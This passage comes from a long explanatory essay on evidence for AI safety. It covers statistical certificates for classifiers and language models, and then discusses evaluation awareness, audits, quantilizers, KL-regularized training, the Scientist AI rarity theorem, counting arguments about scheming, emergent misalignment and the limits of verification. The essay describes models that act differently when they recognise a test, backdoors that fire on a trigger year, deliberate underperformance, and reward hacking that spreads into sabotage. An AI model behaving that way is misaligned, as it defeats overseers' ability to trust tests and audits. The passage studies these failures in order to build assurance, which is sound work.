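To see why, picture the noisy copies of $x$ as a cloud. An attacker moves the image a distance $d$ to $x'$, which has a cloud of its own that partly overlaps the first. The classifier $f$ returns $A$ on some region that holds a share $p_A$ of the first cloud. Someone who designed $f$ to cause trouble would place this region as far from $x'$ as possible, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the region holds a share

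$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the second cloud, which stays above one half as long as $d < R$. Since the calculation already assumes the worst $f$ with this $p_A$, the theorem holds for any base classifier.

Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so the user has to estimate it by running $f$ on many noisy copies, and the zero-failure bound applies again. If $f$ returns $A$ on all of 1,000 copies, then with 95% confidence $p_A$ is at least 0.997 and the radius is at least $2.75\,\sigma$. The same result on 100,000 copies raises the lower bound on the radius only to about $4.0\,\sigma$.

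The sampling premise is unusually secure here. The user's own program draws the noise, and because the user relies on $g$, the classifier $f$ receives noisy copies both during certification and in ordinary use. As long as $f$ keeps no memory between copies, it cannot behave differently in the two settings. However, the certificate establishes only that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, and that label may be wrong.

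Guarantees are harder to obtain for language. Researchers have adapted smoothing by altering words or the numerical codes that represent them, but the guarantee weakens over a conversation. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, multiplying the bounds guarantees only a 0.61 probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens such bounds by using regularities in how conversations develop. In experiments on six language models, measured safety exceeded the certified bounds.

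### Certifying language models

A language model usually draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of probabilities, so even a single prompt has a failure rate. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on that rate without sampling replies. Its program explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable branches, and separately adds up the probability of finished replies that satisfy a rule and of those that break it. Suppose 70% of the probability lies on replies that satisfy the rule, 12% on replies that break it, and 18% on unexplored branches. The chance of an acceptable reply is then between 70% and 88%. The bounds are correct whenever the program stops.

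Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of a violation exceeds 10%. They tested five models with publicly available weights on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. On the task of continuing a provocative text, the program certified Llama-3.3-70B as risky on 279 prompts and safe on one. A verifier that sampled replies within the same budget certified only 34 prompts as risky.

In the privacy task, a reply breaks the rule if it contains any of 3,294 real email addresses. The researchers drew prompts at random from a large collection that pairs each request with adversarial instructions. They combined the bounds for single prompts with a Clopper–Pearson interval to show, with 95% confidence, that each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of that collection.

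Replies in these experiments had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and computation grows with length, so the method is far from able to handle a monthly report. The rule also has to be a program. For toxic text, that program was a learned classifier, which adds another learned model to the trusted base.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, bound the probability of a catastrophic response over whole conversations. They link related harmful questions in a graph, follow random paths through it, and ask the model the questions on each path in order. They use a language model to classify the replies as harmful or not. For the worst model in the study, the certified lower bound on this probability reached 70%.

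Certificates like these are hard to interpret if nobody can tell which prompts they cover. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a programming language for describing collections of prompts. They used it to certify two models that answer questions about images, with 200 simulated driving scenes for each condition. One question was whether a right turn was possible on a road that was unobstructed. The probability that Qwen2-VL answered correctly was between 0.78 and 0.88 in clear weather and between 0.03 and 0.10 in heavy rain.

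Chaudhary and colleagues also found that the results can depend on how a model's text is generated. When they took one ordinary reply per prompt from the language model Qwen-3, the interval for keeping email addresses private was 0.94 to 0.99. When they used BEAVER to cover all possible replies, the bounds averaged 0.52 to 0.76. Ordinary generation had rarely produced the leaks that were possible under the model's probabilities.

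### Whether the tests resemble ordinary use

Except for smoothing, each of these statistical certificates applies to a source of inputs that somebody chose. Moon and Varshney therefore rank guarantees over a stipulated range of inputs above plain test results, which cover only the inputs tried, and below proofs that cover every possible action. The driving results show how much this choice matters. Both intervals for the right turn are valid, but a buyer who had seen only the clear-weather interval would have been badly misled about driving in rain. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993, writing that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment and that nobody knew how to use a figure from one environment to work out the figure for another.

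A small calculation shows how quickly a mismatch swamps the statistics. Let $w$ be the share of real inputs that come from outside the tested source. After $n$ clean tests, the failure rate in real use could still be as high as

$$(1-w)\,\frac{3}{n} + w.$$

With 3,000 clean tests and $w = 1\%$, the bound is 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and further testing on the same source cannot bring it below 1%. A fraudster can raise $w$ by looking for kinds of invoice that nobody tested. The trials may also not be independent. If all 3,000 test invoices came from the same ten suppliers, the firm has learned much less than it would from 3,000 independent trials.

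The firm can reduce these problems by choosing its test invoices carefully, and for most software that would be enough. A learned model adds a further difficulty because it can respond to signs in the input that it is being tested.

### When the model can recognise a test

Suppose the firm starts with a 1% suspicion that its model is bad, meaning that it would write misleading reports whenever it took itself to be in real use. It then runs 500 tests, and all come out clean. A good model would pass every test. A bad one passes the tests it recognises and fails the rest, so if it recognises a share $r$ of them, it produces a clean record with probability $r^{500}$. Bayes' rule gives the suspicion that remains:

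$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.01\, r^{500}}{0.01\, r^{500} + 0.99}.$$

| Tests a bad model recognises | Chance that it passes all 500 | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0066 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.61% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% |

500 clean results are excellent evidence if a bad model recognises 99% of tests, but even 500 million would be no evidence if it recognises all of them. The strength of the firm's evidence therefore depends on $r$, which is a fact about the model. So the premise "behaviour in tests carries over to use" fails the substitution test, even if the firm chose its invoices perfectly.

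In recent measurements, current models fell well short of perfect at telling evaluations from real use when asked directly. Li and colleagues, who reported the AUROC scores of 0.76 to 0.89 cited earlier, word the question in several ways and collect new evaluation transcripts for each model, so that it judges its own behaviour. The transcripts of real use come mainly from public collections of chats and coding sessions.

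The AUROC of 0.89 is not a value of $r$. AUROC averages over all pairs of transcripts, so it gives little information about the few cases that a model is surest are real. A bad model could misbehave only in those cases and behave well whenever it was in doubt. If only one test in 100,000 looked that convincing, the model would pass 500 tests with probability 99.5%. This caution would also make it misbehave less often in real use, but some harms are unacceptable even once.

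*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The paper also cites evidence that evaluation awareness increases with model size within families of open-weight models. Devbunova (2026), whom the paper cites, warns that measurements of this awareness based on a model's internal activity may instead pick up the format of a prompt, which often differs between benchmarks and real conversations.

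The evidence on whether models act on this awareness is mixed, so some clean records may still be useful evidence. Bad results are also much less affected by the problem than good ones. If a model leaks addresses in a test, people can reproduce the leak with the same prompts, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test is at least as risky outside it. BEAVER and *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* mostly report bad results. Tests of ability are an exception because a model might do badly on purpose, which matters for arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

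### Sampling real use

Some researchers try to directly weaken a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity, which made its behaviour in tests more like its behaviour in deployment. A safety argument that relies on this has to assume that the researchers altered the activity behind that awareness. This assumption depends on an interpretation of the model's internals, so it is not independent of the model in either sense.

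The firm could instead remove the difference between tests and use by replaying real invoices from its files. If the model receives exactly the text it would receive in ordinary work, it cannot distinguish the test from use. This suits single questions better than long tasks. An agent that acts over many steps needs a bank and suppliers that respond to it, and simulated ones are likely to differ from the real ones somewhere. Old invoices also carry old dates, which could reveal the test.

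Auditing real work after the fact avoids the need for a simulation. Suppose the firm records every decision the model makes, and at the end of each month a conventional program picks 300 of them at random for close review. If more than 1% of the month's decisions were bad, the chance that all 300 are clean is below 5%. This holds however the model chose which decisions to corrupt, because the sample is drawn after the decisions are made. The reasoning passes the substitution test as long as the model cannot alter the record, predict the draw or fool the reviewers. The audit replaces a premise about the model's honesty under test with one about a random number generator, but the premise that reviewers won't be fooled remains hard to justify when the bad decisions involve misleading reports.

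An audit finds harm only after it has happened. That is tolerable when an invoice is in the wrong category, because an accountant can correct it, but not when the bank keys have leaked. An audit also covers only the period from which the firm drew its sample. In the sleeper agents study, an audit of all the code the model wrote for prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found none of the flaws it inserted when the year was given as 2024.

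## Premises about how the model was trained

Tests and audits examine a finished model, but its developer also has a record of the data and scoring rule that produced it. These facts are strongly independent, but the sleeper agents study showed that an accurate record of safety training does not establish that the model is safe.

Manufacturers draw conclusions about products from the process that makes them. If a factory produces one faulty bolt in a million, a buyer has good reason to trust a bolt that nobody has inspected. The same argument works for a learned model only if there is reason to believe that training rarely produces harmful behaviour. Some researchers look for that reason in methods that keep the model similar to people the developer already trusts. Others argue that dangerous models are rare among those that training could have produced.

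### Sampling from a trusted reference

Suppose a firm wants a program to plan its payments and scores each plan by how much cash it saves. A program that always picks the highest-scoring plan may stop paying suppliers, because the score leaves out the lawsuits. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.)

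A quantilizer needs a reference distribution $\gamma$, such as the probability that the firm's accountant would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$, with probability proportional to $\gamma$. If the accountant would choose a plan 0.5% of the time and the plan ranks in the top 1%, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses it half the time.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition that also covers ties. Under this definition, the quantilizer's probability $Q(x)$ of choosing a plan $x$ never exceeds $\gamma(x)/q$. Now let $c(x)$ be any cost that is never negative. Then

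$$E_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x \gamma(x)\,c(x) = \frac{E_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

To bound the risk of a catastrophe, let $c(x)$ be the probability that plan $x$ causes one. If the accountant's plans carry an average risk of $10^{-6}$ and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's risk is at most $10^{-4}$ per choice. It reaches that figure only if all the risk lies in plans that score in the top 1%. The bound requires that $c$ is never negative. If $c$ were negative for beneficial plans, it could average zero over the accountant's plans while the quantilizer kept only the bad ones.

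The proof makes no assumption about the score, so an untrustworthy model could supply the ranking. For example, the accountant could draft 100 plans and let the model pick one. The chance that it picks a catastrophic plan is at most the chance that the drafts include one, which is at most $100 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-4}$. This argument passes the substitution test as long as the model cannot influence the drafts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even though nobody has checked any particular apple.

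According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. This is because the guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single plan, so no plan's probability may exceed $\gamma(x)/q$. Within those limits, a strategy gets the highest average score by giving the best plans their maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer works.

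The guarantee still depends on the reference. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from, and establishing that trust through testing seems to require many clean results. The firm would need about three million clean plans from the accountant to show that the risk is below $10^{-6}$.

The bound also weakens when the quantilizer makes a series of choices, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and at each step the accountant has a 1 in 100 chance of taking the next one for innocent reasons. The accountant would complete the sequence by accident with probability $10^{-20}$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could take every step with certainty, because each step has just enough probability to fill the top 1% of the accountant's choices. Applying the method once, to plans for a whole year, avoids this compounding,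 but the accountant then has to draft year-long plans.

Performance also suffers, since the best 1% of an accountant's plans are still plans that an accountant would make. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers methods that make an agent optimise less strongly. It argues that they are unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict all of the agent's planning, including the harmless part.

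### Closeness to a learned imitator

Developers of language models use a related method on a large scale. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. If $\beta$ is the base model and $\pi$ the model in training, the usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

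$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the base model gives a reply with probability $p$, a model that always gives this reply has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from the base model. If $p$ is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

If training maximises the average of a reward $R$ minus $\lambda$ times this divergence, the best possible model multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential factor, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

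$$\pi^*(x) \propto \beta(x)\,e^{R(x)/\lambda}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that $\pi^*(x) \le e^{1/\lambda}\beta(x)$. This is the quantilizer's guarantee with $e^{1/\lambda}$ in place of $1/q$. A reply with zero probability under the base model therefore still has zero probability after training. With $\lambda = 0.2$, no reply becomes more than about 148 times as likely as it was under the base model.

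However, the base model $\beta$ only imitates the person $\tau$ whom the firm trusts, a case that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Training a predictor makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ small. This training heavily penalises the predictor for giving almost no probability to something the person does, but hardly penalises it for giving a small probability to something the person never does.

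For example, suppose the accountant would never email the bank keys to a stranger, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in a million. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, with a divergence of only about $10^{-6}$ nats. A model $\pi$ that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite because $\pi$ can send the keys and the accountant never would. If sending the keys earns enough reward, reinforcement learning can raise the probability of sending them to 1 while diverging from the imitator by 13.8 nats.

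Better imitation might seem to be the remedy. Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps far less than one would expect, even for an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. (This ideal, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to compute.) The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis $\nu$ about how the accountant behaves.
2. Choose an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the arrival of an invoice dated 2040.
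3. Construct a second hypothesis $\nu'$. It agrees with $\nu$ until $E$ happens, and from then on it says that the accountant will do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
4. The program for $\nu'$ is longer than the program for $\nu$ by some number of bits $\Delta$, enough to describe the reward, the event, a numerical target and a search procedure. Its initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.
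5. Before $E$, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data counts against $\nu'$.
6. When $E$ happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of about $2^{-\Delta}$, and a model can switch to this behaviour for about $\Delta$ bits of divergence.

The amount of training data does not appear in this bound. More data can matter only by using up the simple events, which leaves more complex ones for $E$ and makes $\Delta$ larger. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

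They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a separate classifier scored the student's replies. Each conversation had a budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a middling score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its nats at the start, because the base model predicted more silence once the conversation had gone silent. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

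With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the base model's training contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the imitator. The experiment showed that reinforcement learning can find a simple, unhumanlike pattern to which the imitator assigned some probability. The outcome was bad but harmless, and the experiment did not test the theory's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

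Changing the measure of distance does not help. A limit on total variation distance, another common measure, allows a model to put a little probability on an action that the trusted person never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximising actions gain probability under such a limit, even if the imitation is perfect.

One proposal is to use a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, no action gets more probability than the trusted person would give it, so a model close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. In theory, the requests for help become rare. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator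 or a reliable approximation, and no current language model works this way.

The accountant's 100 drafts and the base model's predictions support different arguments because a person wrote the drafts, and the base model is itself a learned model. If the worst model takes the base model's place, closeness to that model guarantees nothing.

### The argument that dangerous models are rare

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a certain kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous model. Their argument has several premises and does not rely on a reference model. It concerns a design called Scientist AI, which is built around a Predictor $Q$ that answers questions with probabilities.

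Training should move the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of $n$ observations. The training loss $J(Q)$ is zero only if $Q$ agrees with $P_n$ on every question. Most text enters the data as a record that somebody said something. For example, "the supplier's website claimed that the goods had arrived" is an observation, while "the goods had arrived" is a hypothesis that may explain it. This distinction is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people's claims and goals.

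**Consequence-invariant training** never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, whether through the loss, the updates or the choice of which version to keep. A developer who keeps a version because its customers are happiest breaks this rule. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

The premise also has a formal version, which requires training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves left or right at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecasts. A Predictor with left-right mirror symmetry cannot pull the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5 on the other side of zero. It could still pull the number towards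 0, because the symmetry leaves 0 in place.

The designers specify a harmful event $H$. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ compared with staying silent, and a conventional program withholds the answer if the estimated increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set threshold. A dangerous Predictor would typically have to underestimate harm repeatedly, in a way that serves the same outcome.

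**Rarity within each loss band.** Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands of nearly equal loss. For each band, they consider what share of Predictors would be dangerous if the weights were drawn from the random distribution used to initialize training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these shares. Comparing Predictors within a band matters because training is supposed to reach low losses, which random weights almost never do.

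**Limited enrichment.** Training may make dangerous Predictors more common within a band, but by no more than a factor $C_{\text{bad}}$.

Theorem 5.26 then states that at every step of training

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The probability of danger is an average, over the bands, of the share of dangerous Predictors that training produces in each band. By the enrichment premise, each share is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the share at the random start, and that starting share is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. Each share is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and so the probability of danger is too.

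If $R_{\text{shell}} = 10^{-9}$ and $C_{\text{bad}} = 10^3$, at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous Predictor. If $C_{\text{bad}} = 10^9$, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. Even if every band started with a dangerous share of $10^{-9}$ and every training run ended in a dangerous Predictor, the enrichment premise would still hold with $C_{\text{bad}} = 10^9$. The theorem therefore gives assurance only if somebody can show that the two numbers are small.

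### Whether the two numbers are small

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental health chatbot. To cause lasting harm to 100 users, it might have to pass 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If each of these errors were made by 1% of Predictors, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made them all would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

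An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. If a Predictor answers a billion questions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and its errors are spread evenly in all directions, then on average 0.001% of the errors' total squared size falls on those 10,000 questions. A much larger share is exponentially unlikely. The appendix includes the caveat that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

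This is a concern for neural networks because they reuse the same weights for many questions. A single internal quantity that lowers the estimated harm whenever a user seems vulnerable could cause all 10,000 errors together. The estimate of $10^{-20{,}000}$ would then be as misleading as the earlier heuristic estimate of $10^{-40}$ for twenty conditions that a single phrase could trigger.

The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training receives no signal about consequences, so nothing directly pushes it toward dangerous Predictors. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that does affect training, such as the gradients of the loss. This argument rules out one important cause of enrichment, but it does not quantify the enrichment that accidental links could produce.

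It is hard to determine by measurement whether $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The low-loss bands are the hardest to sample because random weights hardly ever land there.

| Premise or result | Status in the paper |
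|---|---|
| The bound $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, given limited enrichment |
| The posterior $P_n$ has the formal symmetry | Proved |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small for realistic harms | Argued informally |
| The Predictor understands statements as people intend them | Assumed, with informal support |
| The guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched $P_n$ exactly | Assumed; each deployment needs its own check |
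| A working method for rewriting text as observations and claims | Specified as a requirement, not supplied |

As a fallback, the final system is safe whatever the value of $C_{\text{bad}}$ if training reaches $P_n$ and the guardrail is adequate there. The theorem adds protection against danger at every earlier step, which matters because real training always stops before $P_n$.

The argument does not cover harm from people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, malicious queries, or agents built around the Predictor. It also measures danger by the probabilities in $P_n$, so both the guardrail and the definition of a dangerous Predictor can fail to cover a hazard that the data do not reveal.

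An auditor could check for an explicit reward for consequences by reading the training code, and the finding would hold whatever the Predictor had learned. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal symmetry is hard to certify from behaviour. The claims about $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ concern the training process as a whole, like the factory's rate of faulty bolts, so one bad Predictor would not refute them. The factory learns its rate by inspecting bolts. Without a proof that $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small, a developer would likewise have to estimate them by inspecting trained Predictors, and a dangerous Predictor may pass inspection.

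### Counting arguments

The claim that dangerous Predictors are rare has the same form as a well-known argument for the opposite conclusion. The online post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, in which a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, considers such an argument about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. A model with almost any ambitious long-term goal, such as making money or proving theorems, might have a reason to scheme. A model that behaves well for its own sake needs a much narrower kind of goal, so there are more ways to be a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version of the argument, which does not treat all goals as equally likely. In this version, the number of ways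 to be a schemer is only a reason to give the possibility substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that pursue goals, are sophisticated enough to scheme and come from standard training methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning makes false predictions about ordinary machine learning. Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs and then labels 100 new ones. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with perfect answers on the old ones. Only one labeling gets every new photograph right, and most get about half of them right. Counting these labelings would lead us to expect a useless classifier, yet trained networks often label new photographs well.

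Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that this shows only that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that one should count the programs or weight settings that produce the labellings, rather than the possible labellings themselves. A simple rule such as "look at the shape of the ears" corresponds to far more settings than an arbitrary list of labels, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. The question is then whether schemers are simpler than honest models. Others replied that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding techniques that prevent overfitting, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Critics of the hazy version answered that it, too, would have predicted failures that do not occur.

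What matters for a safety argument is the probability that training gives to each model, and the number of models of each kind does not determine it. If $\mu(m)$ is the probability that training produces the model $m$, then

$$P(\text{schemer}) = \sum_{m\ \text{is a schemer}} \mu(m).$$

The total probability of a million kinds of schemer is 0.1% if each has a probability of $10^{-9}$, and 50% if each has a probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Both sides of the dispute therefore need a measure $\mu$ over possible models, and neither has one for a frontier model.

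Bengio and colleagues at least specify their measure, which is the distribution of random starting weights within a loss band, with a stated allowance for what training changes. Their argument and Carlsmith's can reach opposite conclusions partly because theirs counts patterns of error and Carlsmith's counts goals. A random pattern of errors rarely serves a harmful plan, so danger looks rare on the first count. But if a model already has a long-term goal, danger looks common, because many such goals could make deception useful. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent the Predictor from acquiring such a goal, so the disagreement is ultimately about how reliably training without rewards for consequences avoids producing goals.

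Small changes in the training data can also shift the probabilities considerably. In experiments published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a model to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the model often ran past it to the end. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

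### Emergent misalignment

If developers could foresee how training generalises, they could predict the result from the training record and would not need to count models. An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) suggests they were far from able to do this.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As one would expect, the model learned to write insecure code, but its behavior also changed on subjects unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model almost never did. Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising various possible results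 would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising.

In a control experiment, the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code was the same, but the broad change in behavior did not appear. In another version, the examples had flaws only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then misbehaved on other subjects only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

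Later work found explanations and partial remedies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters in text became stronger in the altered models, and that training them on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported a similar spread in a model whose training data contained no planted harmful answers. As the model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, it also began to sabotage other work. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of the spread, though it still cheated.

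These results suggest that we can't read a model's future behaviour directly from its training data. Betley and colleagues' examples perfectly fitted both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "behave like a malicious assistant". We can't tell from the 6,000 answers alone which one the model will learn, and the control experiment shows that changing only the requests can change the outcome.

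They also bear on whether harmful errors are independent. The altered model's answers to unrelated questions went wrong in the same direction, apparently because they shared an internal cause. Such coordination would make $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ larger than a count of separate errors suggests. This does not refute the Scientist AI argument, because Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to start from scratch instead of from a language model that has already absorbed human characters from text. No one can test whether a Predictor trained their way would be free of such shared causes until one is built.

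## Premises about the world and about what counts as safe

Harm depends on what happens after a model acts, and the training record describes only the model's past. The proof about the payment program also leaves out what happens after the program acts. It establishes which orders the program sends to the bank, but it cannot establish that the bank pays the account named in an order, pays it only once, or ignores orders from elsewhere, because the program's code contains none of those facts. The firm needs empirical premises to conclude anything about money, so somebody has to read the bank's contract, audit its access keys and compare old orders with old statements.

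### Smith and Fetzer on what a proof can reach

In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the moon rising, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, discusses the incident in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper written for a meeting on unintentional nuclear war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

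1. To write a program, people first form a model of the part of the world it will deal with. Every model leaves things out.
2. They write the specification in terms of the same model. A proof of correctness therefore relates two descriptions, the program and the specification.
3. The program acts on the world itself, including everything the model left out.
4. No mathematical theory connects models to the world in the way that logic connects programs to models.
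5. So a program that somebody has proved correct may still do what nobody wanted.

A proof that the radar software met its specification would not have helped, because the specification did not account for the moon. A defender of verification can reply to the fourth premise that engineers without a theorem can still rely on measurement, comparing a model's predictions with the world and correcting the model. This is a good reply for most machines, but the correction often comes after a failure, and Smith was writing about weapons for which one failure could be too many.

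The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument about the computer itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988):

1. A proof about a program starts from axioms about what each instruction does. These axioms describe an abstract machine and are true of it by definition.
2. A running program is a physical process in a physical machine.
3. Only observation can show whether the physical machine behaves like the abstract one, and observation never makes this certain.
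4. So no proof about a program can guarantee what will happen when a computer runs it.

Ten computer scientists protested to the journal that Fetzer's article had attacked a claim that verification researchers did not make. One of his targets, Tony Hoare, had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. But Hoare had also written in the same paper that confidence in the results would be limited by the reliability of the electronics, so he had already conceded most of Fetzer's point.

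Researchers at Computational Logic, a Texas company, gave a more constructive reply. They were verifying a compiler, a small operating system and a processor design, and argued that proofs could extend down to the logic gates. Such proofs still need an empirical premise, but it is a simple one about gates, which engineers have tested in enormous numbers. Fetzer's conclusion therefore still holds, but gives the firm little reason to worry. The reply doesn't answer Smith, because verifying the radar's computer down to its gates would not have added the moon to its specification.

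### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes to write the missing premises down as mathematics. The framework has three parts: a world model, like the one a shield needs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish a probability instead of a certainty, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is at most $\varepsilon$. The real chance of harm then satisfies

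$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{the world model is wrong}) + P(\text{the specification allows the harm}).$$

The paper grades each part by how much assurance it would give. In simplified form, the grades run like this:

| Part | Lowest grade | Intermediate grades | Highest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | A trained simulator that nobody can read; a causal model that experts have audited | A description proved to be a sound simplification of physical law |
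| Specification | None | A rule learned from people's judgements | A formal statement of everything people want |
| Verifier | No quantitative assurance | Tests, including tests by adversaries | A proof that a checker confirms |

Independence mostly increases with the grades. A sound proof checker passes the substitution test, unlike test results. An expert's audit of a causal model remains valid if the AI system that will act on the plan changes. If the world model is a trained simulator, the acting system can change without affecting the evidence for the simulator, but the simulator is also a learned model. If the worst simulator replaced it, the original's good test record would not be evidence about the replacement. The same is true of a specification learned from people's ratings.

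### When an AI system writes the premises

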